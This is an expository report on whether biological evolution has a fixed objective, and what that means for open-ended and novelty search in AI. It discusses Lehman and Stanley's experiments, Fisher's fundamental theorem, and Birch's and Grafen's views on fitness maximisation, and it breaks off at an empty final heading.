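# Biological evolution as a test case for hidden objectives in open-ended search

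## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Open-ended search is a line of research in artificial intelligence and in artificial life, the field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots and test tubes. It aims to build a program that keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without anyone setting a goal for it in advance. Researchers who work on it nearly always cite biological evolution as the precedent. Their critics reply that every such program has a hidden goal, and they cite evolution too. Which side evolution supports depends partly on biology and partly on the meaning of "objective", a word that people in this dispute use in at least three senses.

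An ordinary search algorithm makes variants of something, keeps some of them, and makes further variants from those. Usually it chooses which to keep using an objective function, a formula that gives each variant a score, with higher scores being better. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used one to breed controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Each controller had 15 simulated seconds, and its score was the square of the distance the robot covered. The program copied the high scorers with small random changes, scored the copies, and repeated this over hundreds of thousands of trials. Programmers call such a score "fitness", which can be confusing because in biology fitness means the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment, and nobody calculates it beforehand to choose which organisms survive.

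A search for a robot that can walk ends when the robot walks well enough or the scores stop improving. Stanley, Lehman and Soros, in a 2017 essay published by O'Reilly, contrast this with life on Earth, which they describe as "a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature". They would like a similar process for architecture, music or computer programs. Researchers have not settled what would count as success. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions going back to the 1990s. One requires endless new adaptations, another requires the possibility of indefinite growth in complexity, and another requires only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population.

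### The charge of a hidden objective

Novelty search is an algorithm that rewards behaviour for differing from earlier behaviour, regardless of how close it comes to any goal. It stores past variants in an archive and admits a new one only if it is far enough from those already there. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2020) argues that the search appears to have no objective if you look at one variant at a time, but has two if you look at the archive: to spread over the space of possibilities and to keep the archive's members well apart. Lehman and Stanley had conceded part of this from the start, writing in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty" and that somebody must fit the measure of novelty to the problem.

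Other systems draw the same complaint. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin object that POET, a program that breeds environments together with the agents that live in them, still optimises success at a task its designers specified. They also object to systems that ask a large AI model what would be interesting to try next, because the prompt introduces an agenda. *OMNI* (2023) is one such system. It was built that way because an agent can exploit any fixed formula for novelty by producing trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. OMNI instead relies on the judgement of a model that has absorbed human notions of interestingness from large amounts of text. A critic will say that this judgement is now the objective. The complaint may also apply to TerraLingua. Its agents are language models on a grid, with limited lifespans and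 energy to gather, so its designers did decide what staying alive requires, even though they set no task.

The most general version comes from the study of art. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, writes that an algorithm for open-ended search that is distinct from optimisation "proves elusive". Stanley and Lehman had used Elvis Presley finding his sound while playing around in the studio as an example of discovery without an objective. Hertzmann answers that Elvis and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song. This seems right, but "a good song" doesn't specify any particular song, so a defender of open-ended search could accept Hertzmann's description without conceding much.

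### Two arguments from evolution

Natural selection occurs when organisms of the same kind differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differential reproduction). Over generations, the traits of the more prolific variants become common. No outside scorer is needed. Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution* that in artificial systems built on the same plan, a limited supply of resources is enough to produce selection, and an individual's success depends on who else is competing. Types can also coexist by making their living in different ways, which biologists call niches. New niches often depend on old ones, as in the O'Reilly essay's example that there could be no giraffes until there were trees.

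Most advocates of open-ended search argue from this that creative search doesn't need an objective, because evolution has none and is enormously creative. This report calls that the no-objective argument. Lehman and Stanley (2011) give its best-known statement in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, where they say that evolution doesn't search for any final organism. They add that a single fixed goal would get in the way, either by misleading the search into a dead end or by leaving it with nothing to do once it reached the goal. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, starts from the same premise, that biological evolution sustains its dynamics without any fitness function, and tries to build a system that does the same. The argument is an existence proof, since one creative search without an objective refutes the claim that there can't be any. It doesn't show that a particular program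 lacks an objective, which is what Wiegand and the others dispute.

A criterion is whatever decides which variants stay, whether or not it deserves to be called an objective. The fixed-criterion argument, by contrast, supposes that the critics are right and evolution has always had one fixed criterion, that a lineage must reproduce or disappear. Birds and orchids evolved anyway, so a fixed criterion, hidden or not, need not limit novelty.

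Parts of this reasoning appear in work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges that nobody has defined a fitness function in nature, but proposes a reward that leads agents to maximise evolutionary fitness. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes agents rewarded for the spread of their genes through relatives as well as offspring. It suggests that innovation could in theory be unbounded when many agents learn against each other, subject to what the environment allows and what the agents can learn.

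*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why a fixed goal might be harmless. A solitary player who puts black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible doesn't have much to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game is Go, which has occupied millions of people for millennia. The goal is the same, but now every good strategy gives the other player a new problem to solve.

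Both arguments assume that evolution is creative, but the no-objective argument also assumes that evolution has no fixed objective, while the fixed-criterion argument assumes that it has one. Nobody can consistently assert both. A defender who is unsure of the biology could offer them as alternatives, arguing that if evolution has no objective, creative search can do without one, and if evolution has one, having an objective is no great handicap. That reasoning is valid, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to remove the objective from a given program.

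Critics also face a difficulty. They claim that the search contains a hidden objective and that this objective will limit what the search produces. A critic who defends the first claim by saying that everything contains a hidden objective, including evolution, grants the premise of the fixed-criterion argument. To keep the second claim, the critic must then maintain either that evolution's creativity is also limited or that something else about evolution offsets the limiting effect of its objective.

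### What "fixed objective" can mean

All of this assumes that "objective" means the same thing throughout, and often it doesn't.

People sometimes use "objective" to mean a target state, a particular thing or set of things that the search should reach, such as a robot standing at the exit of a maze. Lehman and Stanley deny that evolution has a target in their remark about the final organism, and a critic can agree while weakening their own argument only slightly.

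Sometimes they mean a score to be maximised, with no particular end state specified. Distance walked is one such score, and on one view reproductive success is another. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects that view, arguing that reproduction is necessary for evolution to explore anything but is "by no means the objective". Lehman and Stanley also reject it, because large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so much of what looks like progress would count as decline if reproductive success were the score. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes an intermediate position, in which evolution optimises fitness within each niche but explores across niches without an objective.

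"Fixed" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the rule that scores variants or the ranking that the rule produces. If the score of a variant *x* is *f*(*x*), the ranking of any two variants never changes. In the artificial systems that Taylor describes, the score is closer to *f*(*x*, *P*), where *P* is the population that *x* lives in, so the ranking can change whenever *P* does, even if *f* stays the same. Novelty search also works like this, because a behaviour stops counting as new once it is in the archive. I suspect much of the disagreement about whether its objective is "continually changing" arises because some people mean the rule and others mean the ranking.

 

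A third meaning is a pass-or-fail condition for being kept, usually called a minimal criterion, with no reward for doing better than passing. The O'Reilly essay describes a program by Jonathan Brant and Stanley that breeds mazes alongside robots that solve them. A member of either population can reproduce if it meets a minimal criterion with respect to the other, and the mazes grow more complex even though the program doesn't score complexity. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, Stanley likes such rules because they let "good enough" solutions proliferate and diversify, whereas rewarding the best one can make the search settle too early.

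A condition can easily become a score. Sharma describes Genesis as free of fitness functions, and hard resource limits do decide which agents are viable. But the program then picks survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions, which a critic would call three scores.

If evolution has no target but does have a condition for being kept, the no-objective argument shows only that creative search can do without a target, and the fixed-criterion argument shows only that a fixed condition is compatible with creativity. Both conclusions can then be true, because they concern different things. Neither helps a designer whose program maximises a fixed score, because that designer needs evolution to maximise one too.

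### What "bounding novelty" can mean

A hidden objective might limit which things can ever appear, or it might make the search run out of new things. The first failure can occur without the second, since a search restricted to even numbers can keep producing new numbers forever without producing an odd one.

Mutation can keep producing variants without producing new kinds of things, as the mathematician Nils Barricelli found in the 1950s. In a simple model that Taylor recounts, numbers in a row of cells copied themselves and mutated, which is all that natural selection seems to require. Barricelli observed that however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". Lehman and Stanley acknowledge a similar limit in their maze experiments. The search could go on indefinitely because every slightly different stopping place counts as new, but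 a person watching would soon lose interest. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) distinguishes three types of novelty. Exploratory novelty is another state of a system that the existing description already covers. Expansive novelty needs a new description built from the same concepts, and transformational novelty needs new concepts.

Novelty search can stop reaching new regions even when the space is unlimited. Wiegand ran a simplified version on points with five coordinates, each free to take any value, using seven population sizes and 50 runs of each. Within 500 generations, all seven set-ups had stopped expanding into new regions. The archive kept growing, but the additions only filled gaps in the space already explored. Wiegand's explanation is that the breeding population can become separated from the archive's outer edge, where unexplored space begins. The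 test measured distances between genomes rather than behaviours and left out much of what a working system contains, so it shows that novelty search can stall but not how often it does.

The table sets out what each meaning of "objective" predicts, taken by itself.

| Meaning of "fixed objective" | Which things can appear | When new things stop |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Mostly things on the way to the target, or in dead ends near it | When the search reaches the target or gets stuck |
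| Score, same ranking always | Things that score well against their rivals | When no variant within reach scores higher |
| Score that depends on the population | Things that do well against whoever is present | Possibly never, if each success changes what succeeds next |
| Condition of being kept | Anything that passes | When there are no new ways to pass |

Factors other than the criterion can also impose limits. In Sharma's first experiment, 7 of 12 runs stayed active after the fitness function was removed, meaning that a fair share of genetic changes persisted for more than 500 generations. In all seven, the organisms' complexity levelled off in the same narrow range. Sharma suggests that the fixed physics of the simulated world may be the cause.

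## Lehman and Stanley's case that evolution has no objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley were developing novelty search at the University of Central Florida when they worked out the argument that evolution has no objective. They introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and extended the argument in papers published in 2010 and 2011. Their book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), applies the same reasoning to schools and science funding.

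Lehman and Stanley point to the lack of a final organism, the slow reproduction of large organisms and the trouble with single goals. They also observe that every surviving lineage has managed to reproduce since the beginning, so reproduction can't be a goal that evolution is still working towards. They conclude that evolution is creative because it accumulates new ways of life. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

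### No final organism

Lehman and Stanley write that nature doesn't aim at any point or set of points in the space of organisms, whereas the objective in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm "is usually just such a point or set of points". They also count the highest-scoring solutions as such a set. Their robot's distance score doesn't describe a particular gait, but it directs the program towards whichever gait would score highest.

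By that standard, anything that maximises a fixed score has a target, even if nobody can describe it in advance. If evolution maximised a fixed measure of reproduction, its target would be whichever organism reproduces best. So the claim that there is no final organism depends on the claim that evolution doesn't maximise reproduction.

### The argument from slow reproduction

Lehman and Stanley support that second claim by citing the slow reproduction of large organisms, which they take to make complexity "quantitatively detrimental" to the supposed objective. *Reward is not enough* similarly describes primates' demanding way of reproducing as a step back from bearing litters, and adds that humans took several million years to outnumber most other mammals.

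But this compares speeds of reproduction, and a fast reproducer isn't necessarily fit. A bacterium that divided every hour, with no deaths among its descendants, would have about 17 million of them after a day. No established population keeps that up. When its numbers are steady, on average one of every two daughter cells dies before dividing. In a steady whale population, each female likewise leaves on average one daughter who goes on to breed. The bacteria reproduce far more often, but both populations have a long-run growth rate of about zero.

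Whales and bacteria also aren't competing on a single measure of success. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, considers the idea that natural selection contains its own standard of success, as the rules of tennis define winning. Even if it does, organisms succeed relative to competitors in their own population. A mutation that made an ancestor of the whales slightly larger could spread if its carriers left more surviving offspring than their neighbours did, even if they took longer to reproduce. A lineage could therefore become slower and slower to reproduce while selection favoured every step.

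So the comparison doesn't show that complexity lowers fitness, only that evolution hasn't maximised speed of reproduction across all of life. If it had, only fast-dividing cells would exist. And if whales and bacteria both just replace themselves, counting surviving offspring can't explain why whales exist as well as bacteria. Lehman and Stanley's explanation, that innovation comes mostly from founding new niches, is a reasonable candidate. It is also compatible with selection maximising something within each niche, and they grant that competition between organisms may increase reproductive fitness.

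Lehman and Stanley have some support from biologists who doubt that selection explains the rise of complexity at all, such as Michael Lynch and Stephen Jay Gould, who thought complexity drifts upwards from the minimum a living cell needs. They call this view "growing yet controversial". But it is about why complexity increased, and someone could accept it without thinking that a whale is less fit than a bacterium.

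*Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021), a blueprint for an evolving artificial world, adopts the claim that evolution has no objective and adds another reason for it. Rewarding individuals for copying themselves would misdescribe sexual organisms, which mix their genes with a partner's. This is a good objection to counting copies of individuals, but it doesn't rule out every score based on reproduction, because a biologist can count copies of genes instead.

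### Many ways of passing one test

Lehman and Stanley instead treat reproduction as a minimal criterion. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they suggest that evolution is an algorithm that "finds many different ways to express the same functionality", namely reproduction. Any new form that can still reproduce may persist, and if it lives off something that no other organism uses, it also avoids competition. New forms accumulate passively, without any reward for being new. Complexity rises because there are, as the book puts it, "only so many ways of being a bacteria", and the simple ways of living fill up first.

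On this view, reproduction can't be the target of the search, because the first cells already reproduced and the search would have ended there. That seems right, but the fact that every surviving lineage has always reproduced tells us little about how hard reproducing was or how much the need to reproduce shaped the survivors, because the lineages that failed have disappeared. Reproducing also became a different test in practice, since doing it in a sea full of predators takes abilities that the first cells didn't need.

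A harder problem is that natural selection does reward organisms for exceeding the minimal criterion. If two types of microbe in a pond live off the same food, and one leaves 10% more surviving offspring per generation, the ratio of its numbers to the other's will grow about 117-fold in 50 generations. Because the pond has limited room, the slower type ends up below replacement and eventually dies out. Strictly speaking, it fails the minimal criterion, but only because its rival leaves more offspring, so the criterion rises with the best competitor and works much like a score.

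*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* attributes adaptation to both minimal criteria and the optimisation of fitness. That seems closer to the biology than a minimal criterion alone.

Lehman and Stanley say it is "not unreasonable" to view evolution "in part" as a passive search for novelty, but they concede there is no evidence that it searches for novelty explicitly. They point to cases in which being different seems to be an advantage. Under negative frequency dependence, a type does better when it is rare, and in some species individuals prefer mates with unusual features. These cases resemble novelty search, but rarity isn't the same as novelty. An old type that has become rare gets the same advantage as a new one, and evolution has no archive to stop a lineage from returning to an earlier form.

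Lehman and Stanley's descriptions of evolution also seem to conflict. In their 2011 chapter, they call evolution a non-objective search but also say that it explores many ways of life "while optimizing a behavior (i.e. reproduction)" that is largely unrelated to what makes its discoveries interesting. In their 2010 paper, they deny that evolution has an ultimate goal but call efficient reproduction its fundamental goal.

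Distinguishing the meanings of "objective" removes some of this tension. Evolution can lack a target state and still have a condition that every lineage must meet. But a condition is either met or not, whereas "optimizing" and "efficient" are matters of degree, so here Lehman and Stanley seem to be treating reproduction as a score. They could be consistent if they mean that evolution maximises a score that happens not to point towards wings or brains, but that is a version of the fixed-criterion argument. A designer persuaded by it would keep an objective in the program, but look for one that has little to do with what they hope the program will find.

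### Whether a single goal must mislead a search or end it

The danger Lehman and Stanley stress most is deception, in which following improvements in the score leads to a dead end. If a program rewards a two-legged robot for distance, for example, an early winner may be a robot that falls farther than the others, which doesn't help it learn to walk. Deception arises because the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. The book's examples of such steps include the vacuum tube, whose makers weren't trying to build computers, and the flatworm ancestor whose bilateral symmetry humans inherited. Stanley and Lehman object only to setting ambitious goals, and say that setting and following a goal still makes sense when it is one step away.

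Novelty search avoids deception by ignoring the goal. The programmer chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the place where a robot stops, and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. A new behaviour *x* then gets a score equal to its mean distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

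Here *μ*₁ is the nearest neighbour, *μ*₂ the next nearest, and so on, and the experimenter chooses *k* by trial and error. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 10 metres scores (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. Once the archive contains that robot and one that stopped at 11 metres, another robot that stops at 10 metres scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley tested this in a maze with dead ends that lead towards the exit. They compared novelty search with a goal-based search, which rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, and with a control that picked parents at random. All three used NEAT, a program that breeds neural networks, starting with small ones and adding parts. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, the goal-based search in 3 and random selection in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search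 and the goal-based search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. With the two-legged robot, the walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance.

For the 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes at random, which addresses the worry that they had chosen mazes to suit their method. They ran each method ten times on each maze, this time breeding small computer programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than the other two methods and scaled better to harder mazes. But all three did worse on harder mazes, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps. They take this as tentative support for the idea that some specific goals may be out of reach for any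 search that starts from scratch.

Picbreeder is a website where users bred images by choosing pictures they liked, often starting from other people's. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, over 1,000 users bred almost 10,000 images in seven years. One lineage passed through shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish on its way to a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) gave Picbreeder's algorithm six of the site's images as targets. It failed to reproduce the more complex images and used unnecessarily large networks to reproduce the simpler ones.

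These results show that a goal can mislead a search badly, and in the hard maze it was no more useful than picking parents at random. They don't show that every fixed goal must either mislead a search or end it. A score might have no maximum that the search could reach. Or the goal might stay fixed while each player's success changes what the others must do, as in Go. Lehman and Stanley discuss this second possibility and reply that competing populations in computer programs often settle into mediocrity, cycle through the same strategies, or stop influencing each other because one side has got too far ahead. These problems do tend to occur in such programs, but that doesn't show that they must.

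Lehman and Stanley answer people who call novelty an objective by saying that an objective describes an area of the search space where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no area. If that is enough to make novelty search non-objective, evolution may have no objective either, because its rankings also change as populations and environments change. But critics who use "objective" to mean the rule that produces the rankings, not the rankings themselves, can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion.

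### Mazes with missing walls, and minimal criteria

Novelty search did much worse when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where they could always stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-based search solved it in 2, which isn't a significant difference.

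One remedy is to combine novelty with a minimal criterion, so that a robot must pass some test before it can reproduce. For a maze with missing walls, the test might be to stop somewhere inside the maze. The program still rewards novelty among the variants that pass. Lehman and Stanley called this minimal criteria novelty search. In 2010 they tested it on two maze tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. They presented it as a better abstraction of nature, in which life explores many ways of meeting the minimal requirements for living.

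However, a suitable criterion can be hard to find, and in practice experimenters usually derive it from the task they want solved. If the designer of a maze-solving robot bases the test on what they know about solving the maze, the test includes part of the goal. Reproduction in nature is different, because nobody chose it as a useful step towards whales. The experiments therefore support the claim that a pass-or-fail condition can improve a search for novelty, but a critic could reasonably say that the condition contained part of the objective.

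Jonathan Brant and Stanley's later program, in which mazes and maze-solving robots evolve together, is less open to this complaint. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) reports that the program needed neither a measure of behaviour nor an archive, and that a single run still produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them. The designers decided that passing would depend on robots solving mazes, but they didn't specify which mazes.

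### Whether a maze is evidence about nature

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as an accelerated version of something that happens passively in nature, and they warn against concluding that it is simply "better" than searching for an objective. They don't quite argue that, because evolution and novelty search both lack an objective, the success of novelty search explains why evolution works.

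Even the milder claim calls for caution, because novelty search actively rewards difference and nature mostly doesn't. The search also depends on how the experimenter chooses to describe behaviour, and no experimenter made a comparable choice for life on Earth. Novelty search worked well when it compared robots by where they stopped, even when the program recorded those places very coarsely. But when Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots on opposite sides of the exit could count as identical, it solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

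Lehman and Stanley also argue that a rise in complexity is to be expected, because a search that has used up the simple behaviours must find more complex ones, as evolution did. In their maze and walking experiments, though, NEAT starts with small networks and adds parts, so simple behaviours were bound to come first. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this order depends on combining novelty search with such an algorithm.

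The maze's walls also contributed a lot to novelty search's success. Lehman and Stanley argue that a search doesn't need a goal to keep it from wandering aimlessly, because the world already limits what a robot can do. The version with missing walls supports them on this point, since novelty search mostly failed once those limits were gone. A wall isn't an objective in any sense used here, because it doesn't specify a place to reach or provide a score. But it can determine what a search finds, so anyone who wants to know what steers evolution has to look at the environment as well as the criterion.

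The experiments are good evidence against the general claim that a search can only find something difficult by being rewarded for getting closer to it. One clear counterexample is enough, and the search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether evolution has an objective. A search could produce robots that solve a maze without rewarding them for solving it, whether or not natural selection maximises anything, so the biological premise needs support from biology.

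## Whether natural selection maximises anything

Biologists have argued since the 1930s about whether natural selection maximises anything. Ecology textbooks often assume that it maximises fitness, and ecologists use that assumption to predict, for example, the age at which an animal should start to breed. Most population geneticists, who study mathematically how gene frequencies change, doubt that any such general principle is true. Lehman and Stanley's premise depends on who is right. If selection maximised one fixed score, evolution would have an objective in the same sense as a program that rewards robots for the distance they cover.

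### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which is the best-known reason for thinking that selection maximises something. In slightly modernised terms, the theorem is that the rate of increase in a population's mean fitness equals its additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely values spread around their average, and the additive genetic part comes from adding up the separate effects of individual genes. Variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that mean fitness never falls.

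The American geneticist Sewall Wright read it that way. Wright pictured a landscape in which height stands for mean fitness and selection moves a population uphill to the nearest peak. Fisher vigorously opposed this reading and had even constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. For decades, mathematical geneticists thought the theorem was at best approximately true. Then, in 1972, George Price worked out that Fisher had been describing only part of the change in mean fitness. It is the part that comes from changes in gene frequencies, calculated as if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. On Price's reading, the theorem is exactly true. For populations with separate generations it becomes:

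partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, works through an example. Suppose 20% of a population has two copies of a gene variant and a fitness of 1.2, 40% has one copy and a fitness of 1.0, and 40% has no copies and a fitness of 0.9. Mean fitness is 1.0. The variant's average effect is the slope of the straight line that best fits these three fitness values, weighted by how common they are, which is about 0.143 per copy. Selection raises the average number of copies from 0.80 to 0.88, so the partial change in mean fitness is 0.08 × 0.143, or about 0.0114, which equals the additive variance divided by the mean, as the theorem requires. The actual change in mean fitness depends on how the organisms mate. Mean fitness rises by 0.0074 if they mate at random and by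 0.0220 if each one fertilises itself, because mating affects how many offspring inherit two copies, and in this example two copies raise fitness by more than twice as much as one.

The gap is more obvious when crowding stops the population from growing. Each type's success then counts only relative to the average, so mean fitness is 1 in every generation. Selection still contributes its 0.0114, but the other changes cancel it exactly. Price was disappointed that a "shifting standard of 'fitness'" lets fitness always tend to increase while staying close to the same value, and he hoped for a theorem about increase by some fixed standard.

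Grafen thinks Price was hoping for something that doesn't exist. Selection works without foresight, so a measure of its effect should use current fitness differences and leave out how they will change later. It should also leave out the effects of mating patterns, because mating can change the average of a trait such as height even when every organism has the same fitness. This leaves Fisher's partial change, which Grafen says shows that selection is an improving process. Grafen explicitly leaves open the stronger claim that organisms end up maximising their fitness. A new competitor or disease changes what counts as a good design, and Grafen writes that "a biologist must surely embrace the changeability of the standard of fitness".

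In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch accepts the theorem but denies that the partial change is the whole effect of selection. A gene's average effect often depends on which other genes are common, and selection changes which genes are common, so selection causes part of the change that Fisher left out. Birch rejects the reply that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment that includes the rest of the gene pool. When genes interact, he argues, selection can't act in such an environment because it changes the gene pool. A shorter companion article, *Fitness maximization*, describes selection as pushing a population uphill while also reshaping the landscape, so the population may end up higher, lower or at the same level.

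Birch and Grafen disagree about what to call an effect of selection, but neither thinks the theorem provides a fixed standard that evolution meets better and better. Even if Grafen is entirely right, a process can improve organisms at every step, by the standard that applies at that step, without getting closer to anything in the long run.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

Mean fitness does reliably increase in some simple models, which assume a single gene, random mating, differences in survival only, and fitness values that don't depend on who else is in the population. Birch points out that the result can fail if any of these assumptions is false. The standard counterexample is in P. A. P. Moran's 1964 paper "On the non-existence of adaptive topographies", which describes a two-gene model where mean fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak.

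In such models, sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. In a simpler case than Moran's, each organism has one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1, the highest possible. Half of all random matings are between an AB and an ab, and if the genes shuffle freely, half the offspring of those matings get a bad combination. So a quarter of the next generation has a fitness of 0.5, and mean fitness drops to 0.875.

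Mean fitness can also fall without any shuffling if an organism's success depends on what others do. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because a type's fitness depends on how common each type is. Grafen's example is the hawk-dove game, a simple model of animals competing for food. Each animal has 5 offspring, plus or minus what it gains or loses in a contest over food worth 2.5 offspring. Two doves share the food and gain 1.25 each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, each loses 1.25 on average because of injuries.

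In a population of doves, each individual averages 6.25 offspring before crowding thins them out. A single hawk among them averages 7.5, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types average 5.625. Selection favoured the more successful type throughout, yet average success fell by a tenth. Every individual would do better if the population had remained all doves, but selection does not prevent hawks from spreading.

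### Birch's four senses of maximisation

So far "maximise" has meant raising a population's average fitness, but ecologists usually apply the word to individuals, treating an animal as if it were choosing the behaviour that would give it the highest fitness. Birch separates claims about averages from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about which direction it moves. Combining these two distinctions gives four claims, none of which implies another. In the table, a phenotype is an organism's set of observable traits, including its behaviour.

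| Birch's label | Claim | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum | Moran's model with two genes |
| MAX-B | Selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness | Hawks spreading among doves |
| MAX-C | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available | Sickle-cell anaemia |
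| MAX-D | Selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has the fittest phenotype available | Types that beat each other in a circle |

MAX-C is the claim that ecologists most need, and it holds in the hawk-dove game. When half the population is hawks, no animal could do better by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In that sense, every animal is doing the best it can, even though the population is doing worse than before.

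Sickle-cell anaemia is harder to accommodate. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose people with no copies have 80% of the fitness of those with one, and people with two copies have no children. The gene then settles at a frequency of one in six, and only about 28% of people have the fittest phenotype. The population can't do better, because parents who each have one copy keep producing children with none or two.

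The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein has a partial answer. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a mutation might some day protect against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. Hammerstein argues that the final stop, where no mutation can improve matters, will be a Nash equilibrium. But this doesn't show that populations get there. They will only if suitable mutations arise and selection keeps favouring the same traits for long enough, and theory alone can't guarantee either.

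### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

In a project called Formal Darwinism, Grafen has tried to give the ecologists' way of thinking a firmer basis by connecting equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. Grafen replaces the usual idea of equilibrium with two conditions. There is "scope for selection" if some heritable quantity, real or hypothetical, would be expected to change because it is correlated with fitness. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some phenotype that is present already or could be introduced.

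Grafen then proves four links:

1. If every organism has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
2. If all organisms fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
3. If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in proportion to how strongly the gene goes along with fitness.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available phenotype.

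The proofs assume that there are no mutations, that genes have a fair chance of being passed on, and that all organisms face the same problem. The first version also excluded social interactions. Grafen later allowed for them by replacing an organism's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives. Frequency dependence was still largely unresolved when Birch reviewed the project. One proposal is to count the other organisms as part of the environment. This works mathematically, but then the best phenotype can change every generation.

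Grafen has described the results as supporting "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch concludes that they support none of the four claims in the table, because the absence of scope and potential isn't the same as a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable but has both scope and potential. Conversely, if everybody in a population has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell gene, they are all as fit as they can be, so there is neither scope nor potential. But the population isn't at equilibrium, because about half of their children will have either no copies or two. The links don't establish MAX-D either, because they hold equally well when one type replaces another forever without the population getting any closer to an optimum.

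In the companion article, Birch is more sympathetic and suggests reading Grafen as having invented a different idea of equilibrium, under which a version of MAX-C is true. This leaves open whether evolution tends to reach such an equilibrium.

Organisms can still be well adapted. Birch accepts that some traits come close to maximising fitness among the available alternatives, and suggests working backwards from them to find the special conditions that made this possible. Ecologists can also keep using optimisation to generate hypotheses, provided they test them. But the dispute about objectives concerns evolution as a whole, which would have a fixed score only if the special conditions held generally.

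### Whether organisms or evolution have goals

Darwinism rules out the view that evolution is directed at a goal, but the organisms it produces may still have goals. Okasha (2022) draws this distinction in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. People sometimes overlook it when they argue that evolution has an objective because organisms so obviously try to survive and reproduce.

Some animals probably have literal goals, in that they represent what they want and act to get it. Scrub jays, for instance, delay hiding food if other birds are watching. The jay wants to keep its food, but it needn't have any view about its fitness. Biologists often speak of goals metaphorically when they explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage. A worker honeybee that eats other workers' eggs doesn't really want the queen's offspring to be raised instead.

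Okasha thinks this metaphor is useful when an organism's traits all contribute to the same end, which he calls unity of purpose. But some traits benefit a parasite or a few of the organism's own genes instead. A parasitic fluke makes infected ants climb blades of grass at night, where a sheep is likely to eat them, which helps the fluke and kills the ant. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome, so the genes spread at the fly's expense. Organisms are usually unified enough for biologists to treat each one as if it had a single goal. Each organism's goal is still its own, though, and a hawk and a dove pursuing their own reproduction can leave the population less productive than before.

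### When a single score exists

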